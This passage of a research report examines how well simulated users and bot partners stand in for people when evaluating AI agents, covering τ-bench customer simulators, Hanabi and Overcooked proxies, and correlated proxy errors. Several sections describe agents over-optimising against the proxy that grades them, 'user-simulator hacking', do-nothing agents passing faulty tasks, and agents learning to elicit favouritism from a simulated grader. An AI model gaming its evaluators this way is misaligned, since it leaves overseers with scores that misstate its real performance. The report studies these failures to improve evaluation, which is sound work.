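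Correcting one trait at a time can upset such a balance. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back, and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% of people on the same tasks, and it revealed less at the start. But its uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Fifty tasks are too few to estimate the size of the change precisely, but the prompt clearly did not produce the improvement its designers wanted.

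Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found the same pattern when they reused 483 of these human conversations. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer and no added personality, the agent's overall success rate was 9 points away from its rate with people. PPol, a method that writes a personality for each task, made the customer's messages much harder to tell from a person's but widened the gap in success to 22 points. Their method, which learns a compact description of how a user behaves from recorded conversations, did better than PPol but no better than the plain customer with this model. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, it reduced the gap from 21 points to 12.

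Newer general-purpose models are evidently not automatically better at simulating customers, and training a model specifically to play users may be more promising. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.069 on τ-bench for its trained user simulator, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5.

### One agent can't make a ranking

Each human study had people talk to only one agent, GPT-4o in one study and GPT-5.2 in the other. The results therefore show how far scores with simulated customers differ from scores with people for each agent, but not whether simulated customers would rank two agents correctly.

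Suppose agent A succeeds with 64% of people and 78% of simulated customers, and agent B succeeds with 70% of people. If simulation raises both agents' scores by the same amount, B gets 84% with simulated customers and still ranks first. But if B does better with people because it can draw information out of customers who write three words at a time, simulated customers who volunteer everything give it little chance to use that skill. B might then get only 74% and rank second. A's scores are the same in both cases, so a study of A alone can't show whether simulation ranks the two agents correctly.

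Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the five simulated customers they tried ranked in roughly the same order by how closely they resembled people. But no people talked to that agent, so the test supports the ranking of simulated customers and does not show whether the ranking of agents holds. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to have people complete a smaller set of tasks and to report whether the agents stay in the same order.

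The closest thing to such a test covers a different kind of work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agents that work with users to build things such as web apps and games. It ranked the agents by how often real users accepted or criticised the work, then by the reactions of each of six simulated users. The simulated user from SimulatorArena, the study of AI tutors and writing assistants in the previous section, matched the real users' ranking best. Its Kendall correlation was 0.67, meaning it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order. A simulated user built on Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher on every measure of likeness to real users, but ordered only 26 pairs correctly. The difference of four pairs is small. One language model also labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its misreadings could make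 the rankings agree more than they should.

### Faulty tasks and borrowed problems

Some τ-bench tasks hardly test the conversation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes one in which the customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. Such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. According to *Veritas* (2026), the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, still has 23 tasks like this.

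These tasks can make calibration look better than it is. If an agent can pass just by leaving the database unchanged, it may pass with a vague, rude or simulated customer, and the success rates will match whether or not the customers are alike. Seshadri's study used only shop tasks, where this flaw is rarer.

Even on sound tasks, the automatic score often disagrees with the customer. In the study of 451 people, participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. They judged it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those the program marked as successes. Participants aren't always right, since they may not notice that the agent has broken the company's policy. But even a simulated customer that reproduced the automatic scores perfectly would poorly predict how many customers think their problem has been solved.

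The participants were also playing a part. A real customer who bought the wrong water bottle knows which one it is and cares about the refund, while a participant has to learn both from a paragraph of instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. In the conversations with people, they blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures and the agent alone for 24%. In those with simulated customers, they blamed the customer for 40% and the agent for 49%. They read this as a sign of the ambiguity and misunderstanding that people bring to a conversation. Some of the mistakes may come from participants misreading their role, which a real customer would not do. If so, the success rates measured with people are too low, and part of the "easy mode" is a result of the experiment.

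A filter in the larger study could have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the role properly. This removes careless participants, but it may also remove some of the confusion that real customers would show. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, and one of the researchers would have kept six of those.

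### Do simulated users push back when real ones would?

Recorded conversations avoid the problem of role-play, because the users had their own reasons for writing. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took nearly 1,800 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI assistants. The assistant had just challenged a user's belief in about half of them and endorsed one in the rest. Huang had a language model write the user's next message and compared it with what the person had written.

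Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, a difference of 12.3 points. The main simulated user, a GPT model called Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both, so it misses the whole effect of being contradicted. Comparing average rates would not reveal this. If Luna pushed back 13 points less often in both cases, its average would be about right but the effect would still be missing.

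Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was correct. After an endorsement, it pushed back 16.2% of the time when another model judged the assistant's position correct and 58.1% of the time when that model judged it incorrect. People pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The person repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same person, explained why it was wrong.

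This could distort a comparison between agents. An agent that corrects its users will face more resistance from people than one that flatters them, but the two would face about the same amount from Luna if they were right equally often. A test with Luna could therefore miss an agent that gives in whenever a user objects.

The result does not hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 was much more sensitive to being challenged, about as sensitive as people were, but it pushed back after 43.4% of challenges, twice as often as people did. The size of Luna's shortfall is also uncertain. Luna often answered a challenge with "I meant ...", and counting about half of these replies as push-back cuts the shortfall from 12 points to between 5 and 8. A language model did the labelling, and a different one found almost no shortfall in a sample of 100 conversations.

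Huang tried two remedies. Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations brought its overall rate of push-back closer to people's, but left it just as insensitive to being challenged. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored that sensitivity. Most of the change came from Luna no longer correcting the beliefs it was supposed to hold. When the assistant challenged a user and was wrong, Luna pushed back 52% of the time, barely down from 54% before the new instruction.

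## If several proxies agree, is that enough?

A team that doubts its proxy can test its agents with a second one. If the two proxies favor different agents, at least one result doesn't match what would happen with human partners, and the team learns this without recruiting anyone. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both proxies can differ from people in the same way.

### Two Hanabi bots that disagree

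Chirra and colleagues paired the same Hanabi agents with the two-player AH2AC2 proxies and with will-hanabi-bot, a hand-written program that people can invite to a game on hanab.live. Will-hanabi-bot follows the H-group conventions as explicit rules, and the researchers set it to Level 1, the most basic level. According to its documentation, it can cope with weak play "within reason", but it expects its partner to follow the conventions and does not learn during a game.

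Some of the agents were programs written by language models. In one version of the experiment, the models first received a written guide to the Level 1 conventions. These are some of the average scores, with zero for a team that loses all its lives:

| Agent | With the AH2AC2 proxies | With will-hanabi-bot |
|---|---|---|
| OBL, level 4 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with the guide | 13.51 | 12.79 |
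| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with the guide | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The hybrid is a neural network trained through self-play, with a penalty for departing from a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote using the guide. The OBL figure is an average over four trained agents, which may be why it differs from the 21.04 on the AH2AC2 leaderboard.

OBL scores 6.2 points more than the Sonnet programs when paired with the AH2AC2 proxies, but 7.6 points less when paired with will-hanabi-bot. Both differences are more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The Sonnet programs do better with will-hanabi-bot because they interpret its hints correctly, not because they are good players. They average only 11.47 in self-play.

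H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* gives the rule that matters most here. A hint is normally about one card, called its focus. If the hint touches the oldest previously unhinted card, that card is the focus. Otherwise, the focus is the leftmost newly hinted card. The hint means the partner should either play the focus or keep it, and a "keep" hint is allowed only for the oldest previously unhinted card.

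In an example Chirra and colleagues took from the H-group documentation, the red, green and blue stacks stand at 3, yellow at 4 and purple at 2. A player points out a partner's only 4, which is not the oldest card in the partner's hand. The partner should conclude it is the red, green or blue 4, because those are the only playable 4s. OBL never learned this rule and might give the same hint about a purple 4, just to identify the card's rank. A partner who trusted the convention would then play the card and lose a life.

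Mistakes like this probably explain most of OBL's low score, although the averages aren't enough to prove it. The AH2AC2 proxies also learned from H-group players, but their varied training data and their memory of the game so far may make them more forgiving.

The guide's effect supports this explanation. Seven language models wrote programs both with and without the guide. When paired with will-hanabi-bot, six of the models' programs scored higher with the guide, by 3 to 11 points. When paired with the AH2AC2 proxies, three scored higher with the guide and four scored lower. A developer deciding whether to teach an agent the Level 1 conventions would therefore find clear support in the will-hanabi-bot scores but mixed results with the AH2AC2 proxies.

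It isn't obvious which bot plays more like people. H-Group's *learning path* describes players who keep things simple for newcomers, and asks newer players to say before a game which level they want to play at. A person who had lost two lives by trusting a stranger's hints would probably stop trusting them, but will-hanabi-bot would keep acting on them.

Even so, the disagreement shows that at least one bot has a large error. The two bots' estimates of the gap between OBL and the Sonnet programs differ by 13.8 points, so at least one estimate must miss the true gap with any given group of people by 6.9 points or more.

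A summary statistic can hide disagreement between proxies about a particular agent. Across all 20 agents that Chirra and colleagues tested, the two bots' scores have a fairly high rank correlation of 0.72 (calculated for this report from their table), but OBL level 4 ranks third with one bot and sixteenth with the other.

The hybrid ranked first with both bots. This is better evidence than a win with either bot alone, because one learned from recordings and the other follows written rules. But both rely on H-group conventions, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the hybrid would do with people who have never learned them.

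### Why agreement can mislead

A proxy's error for an agent is the agent's score with the proxy minus its true score with people. Suppose k proxies have errors that average zero across agents, each with variance s², and the errors of any two proxies have correlation r. The variance of their average error adds up k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs², then divides the total by k²:

variance of the average error = s² × (r + (1 − r)/k).

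If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance of the average shrinks to s²/k. The average of five proxies, each with a typical error of 10 points, would then typically be off by 4.5 points. If r is 0.6, the variance is 100 × (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 68, so the typical error falls only to 8.2 points. Adding more proxies cannot bring it below 7.7, the square root of 60. Averaging five such proxies reduces the variance about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones.

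The proxies' scores differ only because of the errors they don't share, which have a standard deviation of s√(1 − r). That is 6.3 points when r is 0.6, but only 2.2 points when r is 0.95. In the second case the five scores would be close together, but their average would still typically be off by 9.8 points. Close agreement can therefore mean either that the proxies are accurate or that they share most of their errors.

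A team can't distinguish these cases from the proxies' scores alone, because an error that all the proxies share moves every score together. Estimating r requires human scores. Without them, a team can only look at how the proxies were made. Dizdarević and colleagues trained both of their two-player proxies with the same method on the same recordings, varying the network and the strength of the penalty. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence about any habit missing from the recordings. Language models playing customers are less alike, since changing the model alone moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. They may still share errors.

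### Six simulators and 60 survey questions

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much error language models share when they stand in for people. The test used 60 questions from international opinion surveys and the answers of real people in 12 countries. Six models from four families each answered repeatedly as a randomly chosen person from a given country. Zerhoudi then compared the models' average with the survey results.

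Some of the estimates were percentages for one country, such as the share of Kenyans who chose a particular answer, and others were differences between two countries. An estimate counted as valid if it was within 10 percentage points of the human figure, invalid if it was further away, and unresolved if the statistical uncertainty was too large to tell.

The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. By the formula above, this means the errors of any two models had a correlation of about 0.5. Averaging all six would reduce the typical error to about 76% of a single model's, and no number of additional similar models would reduce it below about 70%.

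Zerhoudi also tested whether disagreement among the models could reveal an invalid estimate without any human answers. For single-country percentages, the models disagreed more on an invalid estimate than on a valid one 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For differences between countries, this happened 87% of the time. Using only one model from each family worked just as well (88%).

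Differences between countries were easier to check because about two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country. If all six models overestimate support for some policy by 15 points in both Kenya and Japan, subtracting one country's estimate from the other's removes that error. A larger share of the remaining error is specific to individual models, and that part shows up as disagreement between them.

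To confirm this, Zerhoudi estimated the shared error for each question from seven countries and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Using corrections from unrelated questions instead raised it to 24.6. Subtracting the same amount from every model's estimate doesn't change how much the models disagree, so measuring disagreement alone would have missed a third of the error.

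Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding what to check first. Before any checking, 63.7% of the estimated differences with a clear verdict were invalid. Setting aside the fifth with the most disagreement for human assessment lowered this to 54.8% among the rest. About half of all the remaining estimates were still unresolved, and a team that accepted them because the models agreed would often be mistaken.

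Answering a survey question is much simpler than playing a game or returning a water bottle, so these percentages may not carry over to human proxies. Zerhoudi made a small comparison with recorded conversations in which people decided whether to donate money. Every model overstated people's engagement, and the amounts were too similar to test whether disagreement between models predicted error.

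When a team compares two agents, a shared error may cancel here too, but only if it is about the same for both agents. Zerhoudi warns that this needs testing. It isn't true for at least one of the Hanabi bots, whose errors for OBL and the Sonnet programs differ by at least 6.9 points.

### Choosing difficult partners on purpose

A team can choose partners that are likely to expose particular faults, rather than several good imitations of a typical person. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) argue for this approach in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, using the game Overcooked. An agent with many users will eventually meet situations too rare to appear in any study of reasonable size. The researchers had first tried testing with people, but found that players varied so much that they would need huge samples to learn anything.

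They borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer writes down an input and the output that a correct program must give. Each of their tests sets up a situation in which a person would easily see what the agent should do. For example:

- a finished soup is sitting on a counter, and the agent should deliver it;
- the partner insists on delivering a soup while the agent blocks the way, and the agent should move;
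- the partner has stopped playing, and the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

The researchers listed such situations, turned them into tests, then watched and played with trained agents to find more. They left out situations with more than one reasonable response. Each test has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because details that shouldn't matter may change whether a learned agent passes. An agent's score is the share of runs it passes.

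None of the agents that Knott and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Clones of human players passed only 21% of the tests built around unusual situations, such as the soup on the counter, while a hand-written planner fitted to human games passed 81%.

The researchers also measured each agent's average score with 20 held-out partners, half of them clones and half planners. This average often disagreed with the test scores. For example, starting practice games from situations in human recordings generally raised the test scores, but the average stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. A team that looked only at the average would have seen no reason to make this change to training.

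ZSC-Eval's varied partners may not be a substitute for these tests, because averaging only the middle half of the results can leave out the partners with whom an agent fails worst.

Language models can now design difficult partners themselves. While writing a program for OvercookedV2, Claude Fable 5.1 tested it with partners that moved at half speed and others that used different signals. The program's self-play score of 180 didn't reveal that it couldn't follow one of these partners, which used a code based on the number of markers on the counters.

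The main objection to designed tests is that an agent can pass them and still do worse with people on average than one that fails. Suppose agent A scores 5 points more than agent B in ordinary games but 60 points less when the partner stops playing, which happens in 2% of games. A is ahead by 3.7 points on average (0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 60). If B passes a test for absent partners and A fails it, the test would favour the agent with the lower average.

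Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The average estimates how well an agent will do across a population, provided the partners represent that population. The test shows whether the agent can handle one situation, but not how often that situation arises. Knott and colleagues make no larger claim for their tests and warn that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust, because the tests can't cover everything a partner might do.

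An average over many proxies also depends on which proxies are in it. Knott and colleagues trained some agents with a mixture of clones and planners, and others with clones alone. The agents trained with the mixture had clearly higher average scores but did about equally well on the unit tests. The researchers think the most likely reason for the higher averages is that the partners used to calculate them were also a mixture of clones and planners.

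## What happens when an agent is trained against the proxy that grades it?

An agent can gain an unfair advantage by training with the same kinds of partner that later grade it, and Knott and colleagues suspected that their agents had. The advantage is likely to be largest when the same clone is used for both training and grading.

In their 2019 study, Carroll and colleagues held out one of their two clones for grading so that they would not train an agent against the proxy that graded it. Researchers still use this method.

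### Two clones from about 16 games

The human games came from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Carroll and colleagues discarded unfinished games and those that scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. That left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, which they divided at random between the two clones (the practice partner and the held-out proxy).

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score as highly as possible with the clone as its practice partner. In most kitchens this failed at first, because the clone was competent enough to earn points by itself and the agent never learned to play well. They fixed this by first training the agent with a copy of itself, then gradually replacing the copy with the clone.

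They compared this clone-trained agent with a self-play agent and with one from population-based training, in which a small group of agents practise with one another. They also trained a reference agent with the held-out proxy, to estimate the best score any agent could get with that proxy.

When paired with the held-out proxy, the clone-trained agent performed better than both rivals and came closer to the reference agent's performance. The rivals struggled even to match the practice clone playing in the agent's role.

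The reference agent was trained against the clone that grades it. Its lead over the clone-trained agent shows how much an agent can gain from knowing one particular clone. Those extra points probably wouldn't carry over to people, since neither clone's individual habits are likely to be more human than the other's. But this wasn't tested, because no people played with the reference agent.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner, a program that searches ahead using a model of what its partner will do next. Paired with the held-out proxy, the planner did well when its model was an exact copy of that proxy. When its model was the practice clone instead, the two players often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

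The setup partly caused the failure. To keep the search manageable, the researchers made every player always choose its most probable action, so two players who returned to the same situation would repeat the same actions forever. A person would probably try something else. The result still shows that a plan can fail completely when it depends on exact predictions and the model is slightly wrong.

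### The same agents with people

In the user study, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents: clone-trained, self-play or population-trained. Overall, the clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than either of the others. It led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Carroll and colleagues write that the pattern from simulation held with people, "though less strongly".

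The advantage was clearest where the clones were good:

| Kitchen | Clones playing with their own copies | Clone-trained agent with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Most close to an average person | Beat the rivals and human pairs |
| Coordination Ring | Most close to an average person | Beat the rivals and human pairs |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Most close to an average person | Beat both from one starting position, but had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner in the other |
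| Forced Coordination | Much worse | Less successful |
| Counter Circuit | Much worse | Less successful |

The researchers think the clone-trained agent's overall lead shrank because people, unlike clones, adapt to their partner. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when someone was in the way. People could learn to keep clear, which raised its score. The clone-trained agent had less to gain because people didn't need to adapt to it as much.

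The statistical evidence is weaker than the main result suggests. The researchers removed 41 games because the person did nothing, the game ended early, or the person seemed to be obstructing the agent to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent just misses significance (p = .06). The researchers also improved their training settings after the study and reran the simulations, but not the games with people. The published simulated and human scores therefore belong to slightly different agents, so we can't tell exactly how much of the lead was lost between simulation and human play.

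### How independent is the second clone?

Splitting the games prevents an agent from practising with its grader, but the two clones still have a lot in common. Their games came from the same website and passed the same filter. Both clones used the same 64 hand-chosen features of the kitchen and the same small network, with no memory of earlier play. Both also took a random action after three timesteps in the same position, to get unstuck.

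Suppose an agent learns to stand in a doorway and wait because a blocked partner soon moves away. This works with both clones because they share the rule that makes them move, so the agent also scores well with the held-out proxy. A person might instead stand there waiting for the agent to move. The held-out proxy can expose only habits that depend on a quirk of the practice clone, such as a preference for one pot that the clone picked up from its eight or so games.

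Carroll and colleagues also trained five clones on each half and chose one from each by hand, so that the held-out proxy scored slightly higher than the practice partner. They meant this to mimic the gap in skill between a clone and a person. But people differ from clones in more than skill, and they acknowledge that the practice clone is probably closer to the held-out proxy than to a real person.

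*OvercookedV2* reports an informal test that shows what such a grader could miss. The researchers played Cramped Room with the agents released from the 2019 study, including the clone-trained ones, and put plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion. If the recorded players rarely left plates around, neither clone would do so either, and the held-out proxy would not reveal the weakness.

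### Can an agent do better without human games?

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) challenged the idea that an agent needs human games for training. They introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), and in this study the FCP agent practised with partners from 32 self-play runs. For comparison, they trained another agent with a clone of human players. They split five human games per kitchen between that clone and a held-out proxy.

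FCP did better with the held-out proxy than the clone-trained agent did. This is stronger evidence than a win for the clone-trained agent would have been, because that agent had practised with a similar partner. FCP also did best with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games. The clone-trained agent again did better than self-play, so the three agents ranked in the same order with people as with the held-out proxy.

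The researchers had also used the held-out partners to choose settings, which slightly inflates FCP's score with the proxy. With the proxy, FCP delivered 8.4 soups per game after training with 4 self-play agents, 9.1 with 8, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128, and the researchers settled on 32. They had not used people's scores to make such choices, so the test with people matters more.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, reached a different conclusion about human data. Their method, GAMMA, trains a network to summarise a player's style as a short list of numbers and to play in the style that any such list describes. The network can then generate new practice partners from random lists. A variant, GAMMA-HA, learns mostly from simulated games but uses recordings of human play to choose styles close to those of people.

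They graded agents with a held-out clone only if the agents had not trained on human data. They excluded clone-trained agents from this test because such agents "can easily exploit this metric". An appendix gives the comparison anyway, which makes it possible to set results with a clone beside results with people:

| Comparison | With a held-out clone | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll: clone-trained and self-play | Clone-trained ahead | Clone-trained ahead, by less |
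| Strouse: FCP and clone-trained | FCP ahead | FCP ahead |
| Liang, Counter Circuit: GAMMA-HA and clone-trained | No clear difference after training | 91 and 54 points |
| Liang, Multi-Strategy Counter: GAMMA-HA and clone-trained | No clear difference after training | 93 and 85 points, not significant |

In Counter Circuit, testing with the held-out clone did not reveal a 37-point difference between the two agents. This is consistent with over-optimisation, which is how Liang and colleagues interpret it. However, a crude partner can also hide differences between good agents if neither agent exploits it. Testing the two agents with a very different proxy would help to separate these explanations. When Liang and colleagues paired them with held-out self-play agents, GAMMA-HA did better, which fits their interpretation.

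Their other results with people revive the case for human data:

| Agent | Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-Strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | Simulated | 26 | 34 |
| CoMeDi | Simulated | 57 | 27 |
| MEP | Simulated | 76 | 64 |
| Clone-trained | Clone of people | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA-HA | Simulated and human data | 91 | 93 |

CoMeDi uses practice partners chosen because their habits clash. The clone-trained agent scored at least twice as high as FCP in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. An earlier round of testing with people produced the same ranking, so the result was not peculiar to one group of participants. The paper's p-values, some as small as 10⁻¹¹³, are no more believable than those in the GOAT study.

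Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Liang and colleagues rebuilt FCP with 8 self-play agents instead of 32, which may have hurt it most in difficult kitchens. They also had 15 long recordings of human games for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for Multi-Strategy Counter, compared with five per kitchen in the earlier study. The earlier study averaged its result over five kitchens, while the later one used only two hard ones. In Multi-Strategy Counter, self-play agents may never discover a strategy that appears in human recordings, as when CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes.

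The two studies also used different learning algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether human data is better in general. Even within the later study, results varied by kitchen. MEP, which uses no human data, beat the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit but lost to it in Multi-Strategy Counter.

### The best of 100 agents

An agent's proxy score can be too high even if the agent never trained against the proxy. Suppose a team builds 100 agents, tests them all with a proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. That agent is probably good, but the proxy's error probably also raised its score.

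If true skill and proxy error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, proxy scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 points. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top scorer among 100 candidates scores about 35 points above average. Skill and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that lead, and the top scorer's true skill is only about 18 points above average.

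The same calculation works for other numbers of agents:

| Agents tested | Winner's lead with the proxy | Winner's true lead | True lead of the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 32.4 |

Under these assumptions, testing more agents and picking the one with the highest proxy score yields a better agent, but the score also overstates how good that agent is by a larger margin.

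Choosing the agent with the highest proxy score can work poorly if a few errors are very large. Suppose one of the 100 agents happens to exploit a flaw in the proxy that adds 60 points to its score. That agent will get the highest score more than nine times out of ten, but its true skill is likely to be close to average, so the team would have done about as well by picking an agent at random.

### Why training can do more damage than selection

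When agents are only selected by score, a flaw in the proxy matters only if one of them happens to exploit it. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the agent to raise its score, so the agent can find a flaw and then learn to exploit it further over millions of games. A clone's worst errors also tend to occur in situations missing from its recordings, and training can lead the agent into those situations if they raise its score.

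In a hypothetical example, training can change two of an agent's habits. Passing onions sooner adds 3 points per unit of change, both with people and with the clone. Blocking a doorway adds 5 points per unit with the clone but loses 2 with people. Gradient ascent, the basic method behind this kind of training, changes each habit in proportion to its effect on the score with the clone, so it changes the first by 3 units and the second by 5. The agent then scores 34 points more with the clone (3 × 3 + 5 × 5) but 1 point less with people (3 × 3 − 5 × 2).

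In general, write the proxy score as S_P = S_H + e, where S_H is the score with people and e is the proxy's error. A small training step changes the score with people in proportion to

|∇S_H|² + ∇S_H · ∇e.

∇ stands for the list of slopes, one per habit, and the dot means multiplying matching slopes and adding the results. The first term is never negative, but the second is negative when the changes that increase the error tend to hurt play with people. In the example, the terms are 13 and −14, which add up to the loss of 1 point. When a team picks among finished agents with independent errors, there is no second term, so picking a higher score doesn't make the agent worse on average.

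This is also why training against a proxy often helps at first. An untrained agent can gain a lot by learning skills that work with any partner. After that, a larger share of the remaining gains may come from exploiting the proxy's errors.

### Assistants trained on simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that was never run on the reference agent in Overcooked. They trained copies of one small language model as assistants, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI assistants. The reward came from two other language models that judged each conversation.

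They then tested each assistant with both simulated users, a second fine-tuned user that no assistant had trained against, and 283 people. The people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and, at each turn, chose the better of two assistants' replies.

| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
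| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People (preferred to the original) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player by 20 points and its score with the held-out user by 12 points. People showed no clear preference for the trained assistant over the original. The confidence interval for that preference runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small improvement is possible.

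The two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 with the role-player, so a developer who tested only with it could not have chosen between them. With the held-out user, their scores differed by almost 10 points, and people preferred the higher-scoring assistant, which was trained with the fine-tuned user, 57.3% of the time. Testing with the held-out user was therefore useful for picking the better assistant, but the 12-point gain it showed for the other one was misleading.

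The judges may account for some of that gain. The scores in the first three rows are the same kind of reward that the assistants were trained to maximise. An assistant could therefore have learned to suit the judges as well as the simulated user, and it would keep that advantage with a different user.

The held-out user may also have favoured the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, because both users were fine-tuned on WildChat, though on conversations from different periods and with different assistants. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulated user, so chance differences between training runs could also have affected the results. Their test with people is the best evidence that the difference is real, at least for writing tasks.

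Replacing the role-player with stronger and larger models did not significantly improve the trained assistants on a benchmark of real users' requests, but fine-tuning a larger model on real messages did.

Other studies from 2026 retested agents on different simulated users but not on people. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared agents trained with two versions of a simulated user, one with more random wording. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher rewards and learned faster. After testing the agents with a different language model as the user, *LOGIGEN* attributes those rewards to "user-simulator hacking" and recommends more varied simulated users.

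Over-optimisation isn't always visible. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two customer-service agents, each with a different model as the customer, and tested both agents with both customers. Halfway through training, the agents had advantages of 3.9 and 8.8 points with the customers they had trained with, but these had disappeared by the end. All these differences were within the noise, and each agent was trained only once, so the experiment neither shows over-optimisation nor rules it out.

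*MIMESIS* reports more encouraging results with a simulated user that learned from human conversations. Agents trained with this simulated user averaged 29.5 across eight tasks when tested with nine unfamiliar simulated users, while agents trained with GPT-5.5 instead averaged 26.1. The first group scored higher with each of the nine, so the gain is unlikely to depend on the quirks of one simulated user, but errors common to all nine could still favour that group.

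### Which safeguards work?

At a minimum, the grader needs separate data. A random split of games can put the same player's habits in both sets. Splitting by player prevents this, and recruiting a second group elsewhere also keeps the two sets from sharing habits peculiar to the first group. Building the grader with a different method would help with shared technical quirks, such as the unsticking rule.

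Developers can also avoid using human data in training, as Zhang and colleagues did for CECP. Their agent never practised with a clone, so it could not learn a clone's errors. It can still gain an advantage if its developers choose its settings using the clone that grades it.

Hiding the proxy on a server, as AH2AC2 does, stops entrants from training against it directly, but gives little protection if they have the data to build a similar one. An agent that the organisers trained on the full dataset scored 22.59 with the hidden proxies, close to the 22.76 that the proxies average with copies of themselves. This score isn't proof of exploitation, because the agent may have learned real human conventions from the extra games.

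Limiting attempts reduces selection within each team, but not across the whole field. If 20 teams enter one agent each, the leader is still the highest scorer of 20. With the standard deviations used above, it would appear to be 26 points above average but would actually be about 13 above.

Using a fresh proxy for the final test corrects this exaggeration if its errors are independent of the first proxy's. The winner of the 100-agent contest would then score about 18 points above average, which matches its true lead. If the two proxies' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the winner keeps 60% of the 18 points it gained from the first proxy's errors and scores about 28 above average. The fresh proxy is no longer fresh once the team uses its scores to choose a different agent.

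Checks on whether a proxy behaves realistically can miss favouritism towards an agent. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues told a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but four existing sets of checks all failed to detect the favouritism. Zhou and colleagues' own checks did detect it, but they had designed them with such failures in mind. Favouritism that an agent learns to elicit during training might be harder to detect than favouritism written into the simulated user's instructions.

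Carroll and colleagues suggest repairing the proxy during training. Developers would regularly have people play with the current agent, add those games to the data and retrain the clone. This targets the right errors because the new recordings cover the situations the agent has learned to create. However, it requires new human games whenever the agent changes much, which reduces the savings that made a proxy attractive.

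Testing the winners with people is the only safeguard here that doesn't depend on another simulation. It's better to test several finalists than just the top one, since the proxy may have misranked them. But choosing the agent with the highest human score also tends to overstate how good it is. If five equally good agents each play with 32 different people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, the top scorer will appear about 8 points better than average by luck.

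The results of a human test also apply only to the version that people played with. In their first round, Liang and colleagues tested a version of GAMMA-HA that scored highest in Counter Circuit (92) but only 34 in Multi-Strategy Counter, where a close variant scored 104. This version had also done badly with simulated partners, so those results could have revealed the failure before anyone played. The researchers then changed how they trained the model that produced its practice partners, and recruited people again for the final comparison.

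## Can a few human games correct many simulated ones?

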